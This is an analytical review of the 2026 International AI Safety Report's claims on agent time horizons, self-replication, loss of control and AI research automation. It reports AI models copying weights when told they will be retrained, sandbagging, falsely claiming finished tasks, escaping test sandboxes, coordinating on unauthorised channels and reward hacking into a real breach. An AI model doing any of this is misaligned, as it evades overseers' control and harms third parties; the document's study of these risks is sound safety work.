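METR's next major update, on 20 November, was a broader set of tests that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding.

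In one of the new tasks, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the edition's writing group, welcomed the move to more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The November results support the edition's doubt about whether progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields. When a program can check answers, developers can train a model by rewarding the correct ones. This is much harder for a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

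### Tidy tasks and real work

Bengio and colleagues gave two main reasons not to read their projection as a forecast of job automation. An 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. The test tasks are also tidier than real work, which can involve limited resources, missing information and several agents that have to coordinate.

The 2026 edition treats this as part of the "evaluation gap", the difference between how AI systems perform in tests and how they perform in real use. Models may have seen test questions during training, and many tests are outdated or cover only a narrow range of tasks. Even correct answers may be less useful than they look. The edition cites a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort on its documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. METR found a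 similar problem in its own follow-up work, where agents scored substantially lower when it judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critique published in January 2026, went further. He argued that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Few of the tasks punish mistakes, none involves other autonomous agents, and all need an answer that a computer can score. He also objected that METR had timed a small and biased sample of people. (METR says that most of its testers attended leading universities and that they have about five years of relevant experience on average.)

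His points about the tasks are correct, and he credits METR with disclosing them. But his conclusion seems too strong. A test can overstate what agents do in an office and still show that this year's agents are better than last year's. METR also found similar rates of improvement in other fields, which is further evidence against his conclusion.

By November 2026 there was direct evidence from inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

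- On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.
- On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.
- Results depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The curve from the edition's figures gives 44% and 31% at the middle of the two time ranges. OpenAI's agents in October 2026 therefore did about as well on real work as the curve predicts for a 2025 model on METR's tidy tasks. This supports the edition's caveat. Despite the gap, the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

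The comparison is rough because OpenAI is reporting on its own products, and both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. OpenAI's researchers also know their own systems, so a job that takes one of them four hours might take METR's testers, who start with no background, much longer.

Naam used the same company data to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. Both are shorter than the half-hour that the edition described as reliable in February. In his view, horizons for current models overstate performance on real work by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

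Naam based those ratios on horizons he extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, because METR had not measured the models. METR did measure Mythos Preview, and its horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam accepts that an expert may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so familiarity with the work could account for most of that smaller gap. The models and companies differ, so this is only a plausibility check. Still, his evidence is stronger against long extrapolations than against METR's measurements.

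In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six newer models on tasks its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capability index. Epoch is one small research organisation, but the result fits the edition's claim that high test scores do not reliably predict useful work.

Some of the edition's evidence on real work was also soon out of date. It cites the METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. The same month the edition came out, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that newer models seemed to speed developers up. METR could no longer measure the effect well, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to make faster. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task a less reliable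 measure. The true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

The edition's claim about multi-day projects has held up better than its two-hour figure. By May, the claim was in doubt for tidy software tasks, because Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, or two working days. But on real work at OpenAI in October, agents still failed even half-day tasks more often than they completed them.

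But the success rate that matters depends on the question. An employer may need an agent to succeed 99% of the time, and for that purpose the edition's caveats are reassuring. A government worried about loss of control has to consider an agent that fails often but can try again, because one success is enough for some harmful actions, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The actual figure would probably be lower, because GPT-5 failed some tasks every time in METR's tests, but repeated attempts would still help with tasks it sometimes completed.

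## The 2026 edition on self-replication and loss of control

An AI system would need more than the ability to work alone for hours before people lost control of it. In the second edition's chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues described the other conditions and concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

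Self-replication plays a small part in that argument, and the second edition gives it little more than a paragraph and a chart of results for two models that were already old. Since then, researchers have got newer models to install working copies of themselves on other machines, and agents under test have broken into real organisations' systems, so there is now much more evidence to check the conclusion against.

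### What loss of control would take

Bengio and colleagues argue that three factors would have to be present together:

- Sufficient capabilities: the system is able to undermine human control.
- A harmful propensity: it tends to use those capabilities in ways that do so.
- An enabling deployment environment: people have put it somewhere it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

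If any one is missing, people should keep control. For example, a customer service chatbot that can only send text cannot rent a server to copy itself to, whatever its goals.

The edition lists seven relevant capabilities, and does not claim that the list is complete:

- Agentic capabilities: making and carrying out plans, with tools, despite obstacles.
- Deception: systematically producing false beliefs in others.
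- Theory of mind: working out what people believe and want, and predicting what they will do.
- Situational awareness: using information about itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is in a test.
- Oversight evasion: getting around monitoring or switching it off.
- Persuasion: convincing people to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

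These definitions cover only what a system does, whether or not it is conscious. Experts do not agree on which combination of these capabilities would be enough. Bengio and colleagues expect that a system would have to use several in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, which they judged to be beyond the systems of the time. In the laboratory, researchers had seen models mislead people and get around monitoring, but mostly in simple ways that failed or that people noticed.

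A harmful propensity could come from a person who instructs a system to escape control, but the more common worry is a misaligned goal learned in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead. It still navigated the level well, but it had learned the wrong goal. Greater capability may not solve this, since early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in their training feedback.

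Three features of the deployment environment matter most. Criticality is the importance of the systems an AI interacts with, such as a power grid or a cloud platform. Access covers the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are what it may do without asking, such as running code or making payments. Developers and their customers can limit all three, but doing so takes time and money, and competing companies have reasons to loosen the limits.

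The three factors are not fully independent. An agent that is good at hacking can gain access that nobody gave it, so greater capability can also change the agent's environment. Bengio and colleagues allow for this when they write that a system might "gain" access, but their discussion of environments is mostly about the access people choose to grant. In the incidents of 2026, agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them.

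### What RepliBench measured

The edition's chart on self-replication relies on *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the AI Security Institute. The Institute started from a failure, an AI system spreading copies of itself across the internet, and worked back to the events that would have to cause it. This method, a version of what engineers call fault tree analysis, produced four groups of tasks.

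| Group | What the agent has to do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run new copies | Open a cloud computing account, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Obtaining model weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Replicating onto compute | Install a working copy on new machines | Deploy a copy that can then deploy further copies |
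| Persistence | Keep access to those machines and avoid coming back under human control | Set up a system for directing a network of machines |

The groups contain 20 families of tasks. The Institute's page gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. Agents attempted the tasks in a closed environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors.

The headline score is called pass@10. It is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent,

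pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

The Institute tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this model as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pass@10 of 50% requires only about a 7% chance of success per attempt, which is far from reliable performance.

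The edition's chart covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both did well at obtaining computing power but had more varied results elsewhere. Across the tests, models could find their way around cloud providers' websites, choose a server of the right size and make cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity check, which asked for a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity card. Many tried to draw the card with simple graphics code, but the results were unconvincing. Models also struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch and to get weights past more realistic defences.

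Bengio and colleagues used the identity check as their example of a step that "current models" could not reliably complete. However, the AI Security Institute had already written that better image generators had come out since its tests, and that it expected scores on this task to improve substantially.

The models in the chart were also no longer current. When the edition came out on 3 February 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just over 11 months old and GPT-4o almost 21 months old, and Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chart identified the models it covered and fairly represented early 2025, but the surrounding text described the results in the present tense.

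The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave newer results in December 2025, just too late for the edition. It reported success rates on 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. The Institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions.

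That judgement is compatible with a score of 60% because the tasks are simplified, and an agent in the real world would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time, even before allowing for detection. The best models were also weaker at the later stages of installing copies and keeping access to them. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without a prompt.

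### The model that copied "its own" weights

The edition's other evidence on self-replication is a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues specify that the researchers had "represented" these files to the model as its own. The source is probably a December 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, which Air and colleagues summarise as finding that leading models sometimes try to copy their weights to outside servers when told that they will be replaced.

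*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally cannot see its own weights. It produces text, and the weights are stored in files on a server it has no view of. An agent with a command line could copy those files and start a new instance, but only if someone had stored them where the agent could reach them. The researchers therefore had to stage the test by putting a file within the model's reach and telling the model what it was.

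Such a test can show that a model will issue the copy command under certain conditions, which is evidence about propensity. The edition discusses the test under capability, but it is much weaker evidence about that, because any agent that can write code can easily copy a file. The hard parts are getting the real weights out of a guarded data centre, finding suitable hardware and getting the copy to run, and the test included none of them. The test also cannot show how often a model would try to copy itself in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation to make copying attractive.

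Experimental conditions can greatly change how often models copy themselves, so a single rate means little without a description of the set-up. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

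Some copying is also hard to classify. In another study that Air and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues put models under operational pressure and gave them access to software that manages groups of servers. More than half of the models tried to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar scenario in which an agent must keep a service running as demand changes. Adding copies is a normal way to do that job, but it becomes worrying when the agent ignores a quota or an instruction not to multiply.

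The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. Together, these results suggest that models will copy themselves if a task or threat prompts them to, but that by the end of 2025 there was no good evidence of a general drive to do so.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

RepliBench provides better evidence that a model cannot replicate itself than that it can. A model that fails one of the necessary steps probably cannot replicate itself, provided the analysis found the right steps. But a model that can do every step separately may still fail to carry them out in sequence. The rise from under 5% to over 60% therefore weakened the case that models cannot replicate themselves, but it did not show that they can.

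Treating a negative result as evidence of inability also assumes that the model tried, and the AI Security Institute saw cases where it had not. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. These behaviors lower a model's score without showing that it lacks the ability.

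Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, matters most here. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The edition reproduces passages of written reasoning from OpenAI's o3 about whether a task is a test and, in one passage, whether to do badly on purpose.

Bengio and colleagues do not account for this in their conclusion about replication. A claim such as "current models cannot reliably complete key steps" is based on failures, some of which may have been refusals. The size of the effect is unknown, but it was probably small for the identity check, where models visibly tried and produced bad pictures.

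Test recognition also affects findings about propensity, but in a less clear direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or it may treat the test as a game and do something it would not do if it believed the situation was real. This limits how much reassurance to take from the absence of spontaneous copying, or how much alarm to take from a staged theft of weights.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If an agent installs a copy of itself on another machine and the copy answers questions, the agent can replicate in that environment, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested. This is one reason to give the positive results of 2026 more weight than the earlier failures.

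### Replication tests since the edition

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the test that RepliBench had left out, in which one agent carried out the whole process. They told it to break into a server, copy a model's weights and scaffolding there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy responded to requests. Earlier work by Pan and colleagues had reached 70% with a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-32B, but the agent already had access to the target machine. (The edition's paragraph on self-replication does not mention that study, which appeared in March 2025.)

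| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
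| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The highest figure, 81%, is for Claude installing a copy of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, which is not strictly self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, and the researchers had no access to their weights, so these models installed Qwen instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude's result shows that a leading model could do the hacking and the installation if it had weights to install.

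The edition's evidence aged quickly, as the table also shows. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the edition, improved on earlier models mostly at installation. Claude Opus 4 had gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. This fits the Institute's finding that the later stages were the weak point in 2025.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. Over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India without human intervention, exploiting a different weakness each time, until the researchers stopped it. This demonstration gives no success rate. In a more controlled test with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate excluding refusals fell from 19% on the first step to 9%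 on the second and 6% on the third, although the targets also changed.

These rates matter because copies spread only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. If a copy makes k attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the condition is k × p > 1. A copy therefore needs more than three attempts at a 33% success rate and about 17 at 6%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so time would not be a serious obstacle for the better model. But each attempt needs a new target, and the researchers supplied the targets.

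The main limit on the test was its setup. Each server had a single weakness that was easy to exploit, no defensive software, and login details stored where a real company would rarely keep them. Each also had graphics processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such hardware is probably the largest obstacle outside the laboratory, and they did not test whether an agent could do it.

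Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who had no part in the study, made a harsher version of this point. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected a company to notice an agent sending 100 gigabytes across its network. The researchers partly disagree, because large transfers are routine between machines that run AI models, which are the machines a self-copying agent would need. They also cite a typical detection time of ten days in companies, much longer than a copy takes. O'Reilly's objection seems right for an ordinary office network with decent monitoring, but weaker for a neglected server at a small AI company.

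Anthropic later found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (13 October 2026). Reuters also reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete everything. This roughly agrees with the one-in-three success rate of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Palisade's tests.

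These results suggest that the remaining obstacle to self-replication differs between closed and open-weight models. The strongest closed models can hack a computer and install a model on it, but their developers keep the weights secured. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no theft is needed, but it is usually a less capable hacker. This second obstacle is shrinking as open models improve. In late 2025 the AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, an open model would match Claude Opus 4.6 between June and October 2026. Anthropic's October finding is consistent with this, though it used a different test.

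Anthropic and OpenAI have both given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model is released. The companies could argue that replication is dangerous only in combination with other capabilities, which is also the edition's view. Bengio and colleagues reported, as a sign of attention to the risk, that most leading developers now test for such capabilities. But testing offers less protection if a high score does not oblige the developer to act.

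### The break-ins of 2026

In three sets of incidents in 2026, agents reached systems that their testers had meant to keep off limits, which tested the edition's conclusion in a different way.

The first was an escape by a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's account, which Futurism reports while openly doubting the company's motives, the model got out of its closed test environment, hacked its way onto the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. The incident is mainly evidence about capability, and how much it shows about propensity depends on what the testers had asked the model to do. Air and colleagues note that it involved no weight transfer or replication.

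In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The most obvious failure was in the deployment environment, because Anthropic's staff had misconfigured the evaluations. Capability also mattered, since the targets were real. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Of everything in the three cases, this looks the most like spreading, but the model spread a program it had written rather than itself.

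The breach of Hugging Face was larger. OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent investigation, both from August 2026, describe how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

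All three factors were present, as the UN panel also concluded. The agents were capable of breaking into a real company and coordinating with one another. Their environment was meant to be isolated but gave them a route to the internet and to each other. As for propensity, METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than simply to escape. That resembles reward hacking, in which a model looks for a way to score well without doing the intended task. Bengio and colleagues had discussed reward hacking chiefly as a source of unreliable test results, but in July it led agents to attack a third party.

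It also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because these agents did the damage while the test was still running.

None of this was self-replication. A breach gives an agent access to a machine, which is only one step towards running a copy of itself there. The agents in the July attack appear to have been instances in OpenAI's own evaluation, not copies that the agents had installed elsewhere. To replicate, they would also have had to take the model's weights from OpenAI and find hardware that could run them.

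The breach also did not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew what they had done. No system in 2026 is publicly known to have put itself beyond recovery, so the edition's main conclusion holds in its strict form.

Two of the claims supporting the conclusion have held up less well. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of these capabilities, in specific laboratory settings, and that current systems could not use several of them together in real environments. Five months later, agents combined planning, coordination and hacking against a real company.

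The 2026 edition also states that when models show such behaviour, they typically fail in basic ways or people detect them. People did detect the July attack, but slowly. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour to make a copy, so a developer that took a week to notice would be far too late if its agents could also obtain weights and hardware.

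## The 2026 edition on AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems took over much of the work of building better AI, agents could learn to work alone for days, or to copy themselves, sooner than past trends suggest. Bengio and colleagues give this only a few paragraphs in the edition's section on capabilities by 2030, and they acknowledge a "minimal empirical understanding" of how strong the effect would be.

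Bengio raised the question in his January 2025 note. A year later, the second edition set out the argument more fully but had little new data to test it.

### How the feedback loop would work

Bengio and colleagues write that by early 2026, AI developers routinely used AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate synthetic data for training other models. They cite no source for this and do not estimate how much of the work the tools did.

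*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It reports that staff at leading AI companies use coding assistants to develop models and run experiments, and that AI systems have found better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training AI. These examples come from Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's accounts of their own work.

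The argument that this could speed up progress has four steps:

1. A developer uses its best model to help with research, for example by writing the code for an experiment.
2. The researchers get through more experiments and find improvements sooner.
3. They build those improvements into the next model, which is better at research than the last one.
4. The next round of research therefore takes less time, and the model after that arrives sooner still.

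If this continued for many rounds, Bengio and colleagues write, "decades of progress could happen in years".

The loop won't necessarily speed up, because improvements may also become harder to find. Suppose a new model lets researchers test ideas 20% faster. If they also need 20% more tests to find an idea that works, they make progress at the same rate as before. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the arguments against very fast progress, citing research by Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find.

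*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier attempts to model the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both divide AI research and development into many tasks and forecast how much more capable AI must become to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In both models, the pace of research depends on the share of tasks automated and on the computing power available for experiments and for running the AI workers.

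Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, was in the edition's writing group, but the edition includes no model of that kind. This seems reasonable for a review of evidence, since nobody has measured most of the numbers such a model needs.

### What could slow it down

Bengio and colleagues name three possible bottlenecks. Researchers often have ambiguous goals, such as making a model "more reliable" without knowing which errors matter most. It can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. And nobody knows how much human oversight automated research would need.

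A simple example shows why these matter. Suppose a research project takes ten days: four to write the code, and six to run the experiment and decide what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 days, so the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still take six days. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

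where s is the share of the time that AI affects and k is how many times faster AI makes that part.

Computing power may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development already accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing. A company that added thousands of automated researchers would also need more chips to run their experiments.

How serious this is depends on whether small experiments can show which ideas will work. Hobbs and colleagues cite Josephson, who found that the most important recent innovations bring little or no benefit in small AI systems but large gains in big ones. If that is typical, automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for a few expensive training runs. Hobbs and colleagues also cite Barnett, whose analysis suggests that limits on computing power would not dramatically slow the search for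 better algorithms.

Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. Ho and colleagues, also cited in the OECD paper, estimated that better algorithms produced 5% to 40% of the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023. The rest came from more computing power, more data and larger models. If AI makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, overall progress becomes 1.8 times as fast if the algorithms' share is 40%, but only 1.1 times as fast if it is 5%.

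Those estimates are based on how well models predict the next word, and they only cover the period before developers began training models to reason. Algorithms probably contribute more now, so automating algorithm research might matter more than the historical figures suggest.

### RE-Bench: ahead at two hours, behind at eight

The 2026 edition describes the evidence on AI-assisted research automation as "mixed". Its only supporting measurement comes from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering that METR released in November 2024. AI agents beat human experts with a two-hour time limit but did worse than them with an eight-hour limit.

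The edition presents this as a difference between "two-hour tasks" and "eight-hour tasks". But METR (2025) calls RE-Bench's tasks "day-long", so the two figures are probably different time limits on the same tasks. If so, the result shows that agents make faster progress at first, while people make better use of additional time. It does not show that agents can finish short research jobs but not long ones.

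Agents probably lead early because they write and run code quickly, while people may need an hour or two to understand a problem before they improve on the starting solution. The agents' later weakness fits the edition's finding that they lose track of longer work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers a related explanation: on many kinds of work, AI systems have fairly poor judgement and struggle to recognise their own mistakes. Extra hours are less useful to an agent that keeps developing a bad idea.

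The result was more than 14 months old when the edition came out and dates from when reasoning models were new, so it is weak evidence about what agents could do in February 2026.

Several forecasters quoted by METR also doubted how much of AI research RE-Bench covers. One thought it left out novelty and open-ended planning, which may matter a lot for speeding up research. Another pointed out that its tasks are few and fixed, so developers may unintentionally train for the test.

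Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for progress on RE-Bench during 2025 was basically right.

### The developers who worked more slowly with AI

The trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% appears in the part of the edition on current capabilities. Bengio and colleagues do not connect it to AI research there, but it bears directly on the first step of the feedback loop, because AI tools that do not help skilled programmers work faster are unlikely to speed up the programming side of AI research.

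Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they worked on regularly. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Most who used AI worked with Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then compared the average times:

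S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

The developers, economists and machine learning experts who made forecasts did not predict this slowdown. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while the economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a reason to be careful with estimates of AI's effect on research that rely on researchers' own impressions.

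Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on nine. Many of the factors they found evidence for are specific to the setting they studied. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average.

Hobbs and colleagues mistakenly describe the participants as "experienced AI developers". They were experienced open-source developers, and the study did not select them for work on AI. A researcher writing a short script for a single experiment might benefit more from AI than they did. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a trial by Borg and colleagues in which coding assistants improved completion times by 30% without lowering code quality.

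METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February, three weeks after the edition came out. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
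| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the new results rules out zero effect, and developers' reluctance to work without AI made the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

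TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speed-up across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially, and the developer who gained the most worked 25% faster. This supports METR's concern about the missing tasks, since the developers seem to have held back those where AI would have helped most.

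Even METR's more favourable estimate implies only a modest effect on research. In the ten-day project above, cutting the four days of coding by 18% would save less than a day.

### Whose forecast is the 18%?

Because there was so little direct evidence, Bengio and colleagues turned to a 2025 forecasting survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, while superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. According to the report, "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

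The edition does not say which group gave the 18%. METR's account shows that it was the superforecasters:

| Group | Median forecast | Median if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| 10 superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The experts barely changed their estimate, though the edition's wording could lead readers to think they had lowered it from 20% to 18%. They may have already expected AI to succeed on month-long projects, or they may have thought that such success would not make rapid acceleration much more likely.

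METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The gap between their medians shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But both groups still thought the acceleration would probably not happen.

The forecast was about whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power and the efficiency of algorithms in one number. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large.

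This sets a high bar. If effective compute normally grows by a factor g each year, fitting six years of growth into two requires an annual factor G such that

G² = g⁶, so G = g³

Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Studies of language models suggest that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, although the figure could be from two to six. Multiplying the two rates gives combined growth of about 15-fold a year, so the accelerated rate would be 15³, or about 3,400-fold a year.

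Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. If computing power kept growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have to become about 675 times as efficient in one year, which is nearly six years of normal progress. This calculation is only an illustration, because the survey defined performance by economic value and included improvements made after a model's initial training. The forecasters thought those improvements were the most likely to speed up.

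The survey also casts doubt on the edition's RE-Bench evidence. Both groups said that AI beating humans on RE-Bench would be weak evidence about whether progress would accelerate, partly because many expected AI to master the test by 2027 anyway. Bengio and colleagues present the survey and the RE-Bench result one after the other without mentioning this view.

A different condition had a much larger effect on the experts' forecasts. They thought the threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

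The two groups also disagreed about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

METR calls the survey a pilot and its results only suggestive. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. With groups this small, replacing one or two participants could have changed the medians.

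### The OECD's four scenarios

Bengio and colleagues also use four scenarios for 2030 from the paper by Hobbs and colleagues. The OECD team wrote the scenarios after reviewing research, extending past trends and interviewing experts. The team considered all four plausible and did not assign them probabilities.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | How AI progress gets there |
|---|---|---|
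| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Current methods reach their limits, and AI tools may not make developers much more productive |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take hours or days | Gains from larger models and better training continue but get smaller |
| Progress continues | Many digital professional tasks that take a month, with high-level human direction | Investment and new algorithms keep progress going at its recent rate |
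| Progress accelerates | Almost all cognitive work at or above human level | Larger training runs, breakthroughs and growing contributions from AI to AI development |

Research automation matters most in the fastest scenario, but Hobbs and colleagues do not estimate how much of the acceleration it causes. They suggest that AI systems might find new algorithms by themselves or help human engineers test ideas faster. Systems that produce synthetic training data could also support broader reasoning abilities.

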